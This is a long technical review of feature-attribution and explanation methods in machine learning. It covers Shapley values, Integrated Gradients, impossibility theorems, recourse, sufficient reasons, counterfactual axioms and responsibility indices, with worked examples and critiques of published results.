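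A positive score can mislead in the same way. Kumar and colleagues use the model 2 − (x − 1)² with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2, but any change to x lowers the output because the model peaks there. They add that a better baseline would not turn Shapley values into instructions for changing features. The Shapley value averages multiple contributions, only one of which is the effect of switching the feature to its baseline value. This is why each feature in the product example scores 1/2 even though setting either to zero lowers the output by 1.

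### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if a method is complete and linear, no way of reading its scores can reliably avoid these errors for every model in a rich class. Integrated Gradients (IG) and marginal SHAP have both properties, and their axioms are a large part of their appeal.

The theorem treats the user as someone testing a hypothesis. The null hypothesis says that the model behaves in one way near x, for example that its output rises with feature j. The alternative says that it behaves in another way, for example that its output falls. The user sees the attribution for x and applies some rule, possibly with a coin flip, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure the rule:

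- Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which the rule does worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst model.

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 1/2 for both. One who always rejects gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. A useful rule would have to make the two add up to more than 1, but the theorem states that for any rule:

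specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around x, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image or one distant row of training data is enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, the model class includes functions that behave as specified near x and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units, which return max(0, input), can represent such functions exactly.

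"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature must get the score that its own term would get alone. Conditional Shapley values can violate this when features are dependent, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them but leave the proof to future work.

### Three models with one score

The proof constructs models that have the same attribution but behave differently near x. In the example below, the models have one feature, the explained input is x = 0, and the single baseline is x = 1. Each model in the table follows the formula in the second column near 0, then changes linearly to −1 at the baseline.

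| Model | Output from x = −0.2 to 0.2 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | x | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −x | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Completeness gives all three a score of 0 − (−1) = 1, although raising x raises the output of A, lowers the output of B and does nothing to C. Because the scores are equal, any rule the user applies to them must treat A and B alike. If the rule rejects the hypothesis "the output rises" with probability p, its specificity is at most 1 − p, because the hypothesis is true of A, and its sensitivity is at most p, because the hypothesis is false of B. Specificity and sensitivity therefore add up to at most 1.

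The same construction works for any score and for a neighbourhood of any size that stops short of the baseline. With several features, adding one such term per feature gives two models that agree on every score but respond differently to every feature. Conversely, two models can behave identically near the input and have different scores. If we keep model A the same near 0 but move its output at the baseline from −1 to 3, its score changes from 1 to −3.

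Models A and C show why a score can't identify a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues worry about this in practice, and cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Their theorem doesn't cover that case, because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. But the XOR example, where both features score zero and both matter, shows that the inference is unsafe for on/off features too.

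### How often does the sign mislead?

A worst-case theorem could depend on models that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models.

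The slope at 1 is n·a − 1. Suppose the baseline averages zero and its nth power averages m, with m between 1/2 and 1. The score is then a·(1 − m) − 1, so the signs disagree when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). The probability of this is at least about 29%, because the range always includes the numbers from 1/2 to 2, and below 50%, because it never includes negative numbers. In the earlier example, n = 2, m = 0.75 and a = 1. If a were random instead, the sign would be wrong about 31% of the time.

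The result is false as printed because it omits the condition that the baseline averages zero. For example, if the baseline is always +0.866, m is still 0.75, but the sign is wrong only about 1% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on neural networks, using five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess, protein location and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs per network with SHAP, IG, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. For images, they sampled ten pixels and treated each as a feature.

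To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each input, with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. The two tasks were:

- Recourse: does the output average more when the feature is higher than when it is lower? The test predicts "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold.
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparable cases? The test predicts "yes" if the absolute score exceeds a threshold.

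Each method's true positives were plotted against its false positives at 40 thresholds. SHAP and IG stayed close to random guessing in almost all the plots. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some but not all tabular tasks. On images, all five methods did about as well as guessing. Results were similar for neighbourhoods from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

Part of the poor result on recourse arises because the test uses the sign and size of a score without dividing by the distance from the baseline, so it would fail even on a linear model. If the baseline is the mean, a linear model's IG score has the sign of its slope only for inputs above the mean. If the baseline is each feature's minimum, no input lies below it and the sign is always right, which may be why IG generally did better with this baseline than with the mean. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME return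 slopes, which the test can use directly. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every rule, including those that divide by the distance.

The image results are also hard to interpret, since a 10% change in one pixel may hardly affect a network. Bilodeau and colleagues found that changes below 1% sometimes made no difference to the output within the computer's numerical precision. Some of the directions counted as right may therefore rest on tiny differences. SHAP was at a further disadvantage because, to save computation, the software blocked out groups of pixels instead of single ones.

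Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested larger changes that flip a model's decision. To test whether a top-ranked feature is necessary, they searched for inputs that flip the decision when only that feature changes. To test whether it is sufficient, they held that feature fixed and let all the others change. On three datasets about income and credit, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, changing the features outside the top three flipped more decisions than changing any one of the top three, though this comparison favours the larger group. Group size cannot explain the result from a hospital admissions model with over 200 features, where changing LIME's third-ranked feature flipped the decision more often than changing its first.

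### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires a rule to work for every model in a rich class, and a user who can narrow down the class may do far better. In the family a·x² − x with the baseline at ±0.866, the score φ at x = 1 equals a/4 − 1. A user who knows the model belongs to this family can solve for a and calculate the slope as 8φ + 7. For φ = −0.75, this gives the correct slope of +1. The 31% error rate therefore applies to people who judge the slope by the sign of φ, even though this formula would give them the exact slope from the same scores.

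Knowing that the model is nearly linear also helps. With one feature and a single baseline x′, the score differs from the slope times (x − x′) by at most M·(x − x′)²/2, where M is the model's greatest curvature. Divided by the distance, the score therefore has the right sign whenever the baseline is closer than 2·|slope|/M. In the running example, M is 2 and the slope is 1, so the sign is guaranteed for baselines less than 1 away from x, which includes the one at 0.866 but not the one at −0.866. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who cite the impossibility theorem, derive their many-feature bound from the same kind of approximation. There is no guarantee that a large network is this close to linear between a photograph and a black image.

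Gradients don't depend on a baseline. Models A, B and C have slopes of 1, −1 and 0 at x = 0, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient has a specificity and sensitivity of 1, whereas complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

The statement about gradients is slightly too strong as printed, because it uses one size of change for a whole class of models. Whatever size we pick, a rich class will include a model that is flat at x and rises steeply just beyond it. The proof does show that the gradient is reliable for each differentiable model if the change is small enough for that model. One size works for the whole class if its models share a limit on curvature. So the applicant can use a gradient to tell whether an extra dollar would help, but perhaps not whether an extra 10,000 would.

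The theorem also assumes that the user sees only one explanation. Two explanations with the same baseline would reveal more, because completeness makes the change in total score equal to the change in output. But someone who can choose the second input could compare the outputs directly, without using the scores.

### Asking the model directly

To find out what happens when a feature such as income changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again. They prove that this method can detect a spurious feature as reliably as we like, provided that the model's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple L of the change in a feature.

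Suppose L is 1, the feature may rise by up to 0.05, and the auditor wants to detect any effect of at least 0.01. The auditor only needs to split the range into three equal parts, run the model at the middle of each, and compare the results with the output at x. Every point in the range is within 0.0084 of one of these three, so if there is an effect of 0.01 anywhere, there is an effect of at least 0.0016 at one of them.

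Their own procedure runs the model at n random points instead. According to their formula, it detects the effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ, where ε is the size of the effect and δ is the length of the range. For five points this gives 92%. But the formula assumes that the effect peaks far enough inside the range to fall off on both sides. If it peaks at the end of the range, the factor of 2 disappears and the probability can be as low as 67%.

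The number of model runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random runs detect the effect more than 90% of the time. If the effect can be confined to a corner of the range, the worst case rises to about 22 million. A grid with three values per feature needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs and always detects the effect. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, however the points are chosen.

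Checking one feature at a time therefore takes far less computation than checking every combination. The guarantee also depends on knowing L. In the first example, a model ten times as steep would need 25 points instead of three. A loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so the lender would have to run these checks and report the results. Like marginal Shapley values, the results describe the effect of changing the numbers entered into the model. The effect of a change in a person's circumstances also depends on the causal graph.

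### Recourse and stability

Even someone with full access to the model has trouble turning the answers into an attribution. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the list of scores as a direction to move in. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever the user can reach a point that improves the decision enough, this direction leads to such a point. If no such point exists, the scores may be anything. The definition allows for features that the user can't change, such as age.

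They prove that for any reasonable way of measuring the improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. A recourse sensitive method for that model can't satisfy a Lipschitz bound either, since that would imply continuity.

The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose users can move by at most 1 and want to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right works for anyone at −0.25 or above, and moving left works for anyone at 0.25 or below. To point users in a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction to a user who could succeed by going either way. SmoothGrad gives a score of 2x for this model, so this happens at x = 0.

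IG can fail over a much wider range. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, its score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. To lower the output, a user at x = 2 has to move right, and one at x = −2 has to move left. But both would move left if they followed the sign of the score, and both would move right if they reversed it because they want a lower output.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that accepts a profile photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, gradients, IG, SmoothGrad and standard LIME gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background would have made the photo acceptable. Another version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score, but the photo would still be rejected if every pixel were brightened equally, because the contrast would not change.

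Fokkema and colleagues' result applies to every method that returns one list of scores, because it doesn't assume completeness or linearity, but the failure it describes arises where the best direction switches. The impossibility theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues covers a different failure. It applies at any input, but only to methods that are complete and linear.

The conflict does not arise if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. An attribution that points to the nearest acceptable input is then both continuous and recourse sensitive. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few complex models do. A more practical option is to give the user several directions instead of one. If only one direction is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability, because a loan applicant gains little from stable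 advice that doesn't help them get the loan.

### Later repairs and tests

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) respond to the impossibility theorem by replacing the distant baseline with random noise around the explained input. Their value function is the variance of the output when a given set of features stays fixed and the rest vary. A feature's score is the Shapley-weighted average reduction in variance from fixing it. They report better results than KernelSHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

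This is a sensible approach to spurious features, because a feature that the model ignores near x now scores close to zero however the model behaves far away. It can't provide recourse, though, because reversing the sign of a model leaves the variance of its output unchanged. For example, x² − x and x − x² get the same score at x = 1, although the first rises there and the second falls. The user also has to choose the width of the noise, which sets how large a change the explanation describes.

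Other recent work uses language models as readers to test whether attributions can be used to predict a model's behaviour. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) explained 60 weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use. For each forecast, they changed the three features with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25%. They gave the SHAP values to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two older models, and asked them to predict whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay within 5%.

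The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "up". Adding a written explanation of the SHAP values raised the figure to 58%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Every condition included the SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. The models could have guessed from general knowledge that a household will use more electricity this week if it used more last week.

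In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's second answer, with or without an explanation of the first. Compared with no explanation, naming the sentence with the highest attribution score raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the top-scoring word or phrase changed it by at most about 1 point in either direction.

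This is encouraging for sentence-level attributions, but the test is looser than counterfactual consistency because the question changes while the highlighted sentence stays the same. The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped more, raising exact matches by 18 to 24 points. Much of that gain depended little on which model produced the reasoning. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised exact matches by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers.

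## What must explanations made of rules or counterfactuals satisfy?

An explanation can use feature values, instead of a list of scores, to show what fixed a decision or what would change it. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any value would lose the guarantee. A counterfactual is a change to the input that alters the prediction.

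*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) gives the example of a college admissions classifier with four yes/no features: whether an applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has work experience (W) and has good grades (G). The classifier admits everyone who passed the exam, except first-time applicants with neither work experience nor good grades.

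Suppose the classifier rejects a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither work experience nor good grades. The only minimal sufficient reason is {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0}, because the classifier rejects everyone with these values, whether or not they passed the exam. Each of the three smallest counterfactuals makes one change: she applies again (F = 0), gains work experience (W = 1) or gets good grades (G = 1).

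An applicant with all four features equal to 1 is admitted, and this decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, {E = 1, W = 1} and {E = 1, G = 1}. The minimal changes that would reverse it are failing the exam, or losing both the work experience and the good grades. Each change must involve a feature from every sufficient reason, because a change that left one of those reasons intact could not alter the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) explain in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that all the minimal sufficient reasons can be worked out from the minimal changes, and vice versa.

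### Axioms for sufficient reasons

Amgoud and Ben-Naim study methods that explain a whole class, such as "admitted", rather than one applicant's result. Four of their ten axioms do most of the work:

- Feasibility: each reason occurs in at least one input of the class.
- Representativity: each input of the class contains at least one of the reasons.
- Irreducibility: no reason contains a value it could do without.
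- Coherence: no possible input contains reasons for two different classes.

For the admissions classifier, these axioms allow only one answer. The reasons for admission are {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, W = 1} and {E = 1, G = 1}, and the reasons for rejection are {E = 0} and {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0}.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that, for any classifier, only the method that lists every minimal sufficient reason satisfies all four axioms. This is slightly too strong. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if x₁ = x₂ = 1 or if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and returns 0 otherwise. The minimal sufficient reasons for 1 are {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1}, {x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1} and {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1}. Every input that contains the third also contains one of the first two, so a method can leave out the third without violating any of the axioms. The axioms do guarantee that a method gives only minimal sufficient reasons and gives at least one for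 every input.

Another axiom, coreness, allows a reason to contain only values that every input of the class shares. Everyone the classifier admits has passed the exam, so {E = 1} qualifies as a reason for admission, although passing is necessary for admission but not sufficient. Rejected applicants have no value in common, so a method that satisfies coreness cannot give an informative reason for rejection.

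### Reasons drawn from a dataset

Checking that a reason is sufficient means considering every possible input, which is infeasible for most large models. Practical methods use a sample instead. Anchors, for example, looks for an if-then rule that holds for nearly all the altered inputs it samples.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim represent Anchors and LIME by a simplified method that returns the minimal sets of values that look sufficient in a sample. This method always gives a non-empty reason and satisfies feasibility and irreducibility. It violates coherence, representativity and coreness, and its reasons may include values that have no effect on the class. The theorem behind these results requires a sample that leaves out some inputs, because with all of them the method returns the true minimal reasons. The simplified method resembles Anchors more than LIME, which returns weights rather than rules.

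*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) illustrates a violation of coherence with a dataset of 101 zoo animals, each described by 16 features. In the dataset, every animal that gives milk is a mammal and every animal with feathers is a bird. The minimal reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal is therefore "gives milk", and the minimal reason for classifying the crow as a bird is "has feathers". These reasons violate coherence because an animal with both features would have to be both a mammal and a bird.

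They prove that no method can always give a reason, use only the input's own values, and satisfy both coherence and irreducibility. Three data points are enough to show this:

| x₁ | x₂ | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | C |

Only the first input has x₂ = 1, so that value alone looks sufficient for class A, and irreducibility rules out adding x₁ = 0. By the same argument, x₁ = 1 is the only reason allowed for class B. But the unseen input (1, 1) contains both reasons.

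Giving up irreducibility resolves the conflict. If the reasons are the longer sets {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1} and {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0}, no instance can satisfy both, as coherence requires. Amgoud and colleagues prefer this choice because the law may entitle people to an explanation, and because they consider an unnecessary value in a reason less harmful than incoherence. They propose two methods that always give a reason, satisfy coherence and run in polynomial time.

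The first keeps only the reasons that don't conflict with any other candidate reason in the dataset. It can always use the whole input if no shorter reason qualifies, but its explanations can be very long. For the antelope, one explanation lists 14 of the 16 features, and removing any of them would create a possible conflict.

The second fits a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole dataset, then finds sufficient reasons for the tree's predictions. The reasons are "gives milk" for the antelope and "gives no milk and has feathers" for the crow, which are short and can't both hold for the same animal. But the tree may disagree with the classifier on animals outside the dataset. If the classifier calls some unseen milk-giving animal a reptile, the antelope's explanation is still coherent but wrong about the classifier.

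### Five kinds of counterfactual

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* applies the same approach to explanations of how a prediction could have been different. It proposes nine axioms:

- Success: there is always at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: inputs with the same prediction get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation contains only values that the input has.
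- Coreness: an explanation contains only values shared by every input with that prediction.
- Novelty: an explanation contains only values that the input lacks.
- Sceptical validity: if the explanation's values all change and the rest of the input stays the same, the prediction changes, whatever the new values are.
- Strong validity: no input that contains the explanation gets the original prediction.
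- Weak validity: putting the explanation's values into the input changes the prediction.

Feasibility and novelty suit different phrasings of a counterfactual. "If you did not lack work experience, we would have admitted you" names a value the applicant has (no work experience), while "if you had work experience, we would have admitted you" names one she lacks. The paper calls the first kind necessary reasons and the second sufficient reasons. These sufficient reasons are enough to change the prediction, unlike the sufficient reasons above, which are enough to guarantee it.

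Combinations of these axioms characterise five families of method. The last column lists the smallest explanations that each family allows for the rejected applicant:

| Family | Axioms | Explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global necessary | Coreness, non-triviality | None |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, sceptical validity | {F = 1}, {W = 0}, {G = 0} |
| Global sufficient | Strong validity | {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, W = 1}, {E = 1, G = 1} |
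| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, strong validity | None |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, weak validity | {F = 0}, {W = 1}, {G = 1} |

The two empty entries illustrate two of the paper's seven impossibility results. Success, non-triviality and coreness are incompatible because the inputs in a class may have no value in common, as with rejected applicants. Success, novelty and strong validity are incompatible because a guarantee may depend on a value the input already has. In this example, no set of values guarantees admission unless it includes a pass in the exam. The applicant has already passed, so an explanation that mentions the pass would violate novelty.

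A third result is that success, feasibility and sceptical validity are incompatible. The paper's example is a classifier that suggests an outing for a friend based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema to someone who likes reading. Hot weather would change the suggestion to the beach, but mild weather would not. A love of skiing would change it to the mountains, but a love of climbing would not. Changing both features doesn't guarantee a different suggestion either, because the classifier also suggests the cinema to skiers in mild weather. So no explanation made of the person's own values satisfies sceptical validity. The incompatibility arises only if some feature has at least three values. A yes/no feature can change in only one way, so if all features are yes/no, some set of changes always works.

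The other four results are more obvious. An explanation can't consist both of values the input has and of values it lacks, and putting an input's own values back into it changes nothing. The inputs in a class also can't always share the same non-empty explanation if it must contain only values they all have, or only values they all lack. The paper proves that every other combination of the nine axioms is possible, except those where one axiom implies another.

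Nearly all existing counterfactual methods belong to the credulous family. They look for the nearest input with a different prediction, where "nearest" means either the fewest changed features or the shortest distance by some measure. The guarantee is weak but suits someone seeking a better decision. Gaining work experience would get this applicant in, even though it would not help someone who failed the exam. A regulator who wants to know how the classifier treats people in general would need one of the global families. The paper argues that people will prefer necessary reasons because they are short, but it includes no user study to test this. For a classifier written as a Boolean formula, finding an explanation is NP-hard for four of the five families, so exact methods may be slow on large models.

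### Can an irrelevant feature have the highest Shapley score?

A feature is logically relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, or equivalently, to at least one minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. For the rejected applicant, F, W and G are relevant and the exam is not.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported that Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one. In an example from Marques-Silva and Huang, a classifier returns 1 exactly when x₁ = 0 and one of the other three features is 1 while the remaining two are 0. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. The only minimal sufficient reason is {x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 0}, so x₁ is irrelevant. Averaging the output over all values of the unknown features, which are equally likely and independent, gives these Shapley values:

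| Feature | Logically relevant? | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | No | 0.1719 |
| x₂ | Yes | −0.1198 |
| x₃ | Yes | −0.1198 |
| x₄ | Yes | −0.1198 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. Because the features are independent, choosing between the marginal and conditional value functions would not help.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables at all 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input in 61.72% of the functions, but in only about 10% of individual predictions. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 0.16% of predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the finding to functions with any number of variables. The four-variable counts don't measure how often this happens in trained models.

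Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. The natural reply is that the scores measure something other than relevance. For the rejected applicant, if all 16 combinations of features are equally likely, the exam gets +0.266 and the other three features get −0.234 each, so the irrelevant feature again has the largest score. But passing the exam raises an applicant's average chance of admission more than anything else does, so it is correct to count it in her favour. To see why she was rejected, one should look at the negative scores, which belong to exactly the three relevant features.

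Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because an irrelevant feature plays no part in fixing or changing the prediction, whatever the sign of its score. But the sign seems to matter a good deal in their own counts, where an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 predictions but outranked a relevant one whose score had the same sign in only 11,776. The dummy property doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the admissions classifier does use the exam.

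*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that is harder for defenders of Shapley values to answer. Its model returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has one of 0.25. Learning x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if x₂ is still unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x₂ is already known, so the two contributions cancel. Both scores are correct as average contributions, but a reader who takes zero to mean "unimportant" will overlook the feature that determines the output. Similar examples exist for models that satisfy a Lipschitz bound.

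### Changing the value function

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the possible objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist, including ones with baselines. A baseline doesn't solve the problem in the admissions example. If the baseline sets all four features to 0, the exam gets a score of 1/2, F gets −1/2, and W and G get 0 although both are relevant.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the value function alone and keeps Shapley's rule. It proposes setting v(S) = 1 if the known values in S determine the prediction and v(S) = 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, the user chooses how small a change counts as no change. The rejected applicant's scores become 1/3 each for F, W and G, and 0 for the exam. In the two-feature model, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

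With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so all its contributions are zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, and no negative contribution can cancel this, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

After this repair, the scores always sum to 1 instead of to the change in output, and they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They are also no longer linear in the model, because doubling its output leaves them unchanged (if the tolerance doubles too). "Sufficient" means sufficient for every combination of the other features, so one rare or impossible combination can change the scores. The new scores are better for finding out what fixed a decision, and the older ones are better for finding out how the output came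 to differ from its average.

The new scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) treats the old and new scores as Shapley values of two different games. It points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can be tractable in general. The program nuSHAP approximates the new scores by sampling orders of features. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which brings back the risk of false reasons.

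Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. The average similarity was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data but 0.00 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with the iris result. The comparison shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is more useful.

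### Turning reasons into scores

A single sufficient reason can leave out much of what mattered. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. Someone who meets all these conditions has three minimal sufficient reasons. If the lender reports only the one about age and education, the applicant can't tell that the credit score would have been enough by itself.

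They therefore combine all the minimal sufficient reasons into scores, in three ways:

- The Holler-Packel index counts the reasons that contain a feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also adds up these reasons, but each counts for 1 divided by its size.
- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature.

In the loan example, the Holler-Packel index gives all four features a score of 1. The other two indices give 1 to the credit score and the bank balance and 1/2 to age and purpose.

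Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick had earlier defined the same indices for but-for causes in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021). A but-for cause is a minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction. If a lender requires a credit score above 700 and a balance above $3,000, an applicant with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500 has one but-for cause of rejection, the balance. The method assumes that the features don't affect one another in the world.

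The choice between sufficient reasons and but-for causes can change the ranking of features. The table gives the scores of E, W and G, in that order, for the applicant with all four features equal to 1. It omits a constant factor that the 2021 paper uses in the first two indices. F scores 0 throughout.

| Index | From sufficient reasons | From but-for causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holler-Packel | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
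| Deegan-Packel | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The responsibility index based on causes ranks the exam first, because failing it would be enough to lose the place. The same index based on sufficient reasons ranks the exam, work experience and good grades equally, because passing the exam secures a place only when combined with one of the other two.

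The Deegan-Packel, Holler-Packel and responsibility indices are each the only index that satisfies a particular list of axioms. All three are symmetric and give zero to features that appear in no reason. The first two also satisfy minimal monotonicity, which means that a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it and can't fall when more such reasons are added. Their axioms differ only in the total the scores must sum to, which is the number of reasons for Deegan-Packel and the sum of the reasons' sizes for Holler-Packel. The responsibility index's axioms instead require features in smaller reasons to score at least as high as those in larger ones, give a score of 1 to a feature whose only reason is itself, and limit what features can gain by merging into one.

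If an index satisfies symmetry and minimal monotonicity and gives irrelevant features a score of 0, its scores cannot always sum to 1. When {x₁} is the only reason, every other feature scores 0, so x₁ must score 1 for the total to be 1. If {x₂} becomes a second reason, the reasons containing x₁ don't change, so by minimal monotonicity x₁ still scores 1. By symmetry x₂ also scores 1, and the total is 2. The Shapley values based on sufficiency do sum to 1, but they lower the score of x₁ to 1/2 in the second case, which violates minimal monotonicity.

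Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on models designed to fool LIME and SHAP. One model predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from race alone, but switched to two harmless features for inputs unlike the data. LIME never ranked race among the top three features. The responsibility index ranked it first for 92% of defendants, and the other two indices for about 85%. But the responsibility index allows ties, and it also ranked each harmless feature first for 60% of defendants. The other two indices did so for only 16%, so they separated race from the rest more clearly. In a similar attack on SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for 42% of defendants and the three indices did so for 87% to 95%. The researchers had to find every minimal sufficient reason for each prediction, which would be much harder for a large network.

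Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, go further and treat responsibility as the correct answer. They define a variable's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one alters the output. For the applicant with all four features equal to 1, work experience scores 1/2, because changing it alters the output only after good grades changes to 0. This agrees with the index based on but-for causes.

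On random Boolean formulas in which raising a variable can either raise or lower the output, Shapley values identified the most responsible variables in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the test. KernelSHAP did so in under 4%, and B-ReX, which the researchers themselves designed to approximate responsibility, in 34% to 78%. KernelSHAP's result suggests a fault, because it did far worse than the Shapley values it approximates. The low figures for Shapley values are weaker evidence of a fault, because Shapley values and responsibility are different quantities even when both are computed exactly.

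## Which well-known methods satisfy which properties?

Most explanation software returns scores rather than rules, and its users mostly choose among about a dozen attribution methods. Five properties distinguish these methods fairly well: completeness, the dummy property, continuity, sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance.

### Sensitivity(a)

Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for a feature if it alone differs between baseline and input and the output differs too. Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients break this rule with a very small network:

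f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The output differs by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient saliency gives x a score of 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the IG score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

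A classifier that is nearly certain of its answer is often on a flat stretch like this. In a smooth example from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034. The gradient still satisfies Sensitivity(a) because 0.034 isn't zero, so a method can meet this weak requirement while badly understating a feature's effect.

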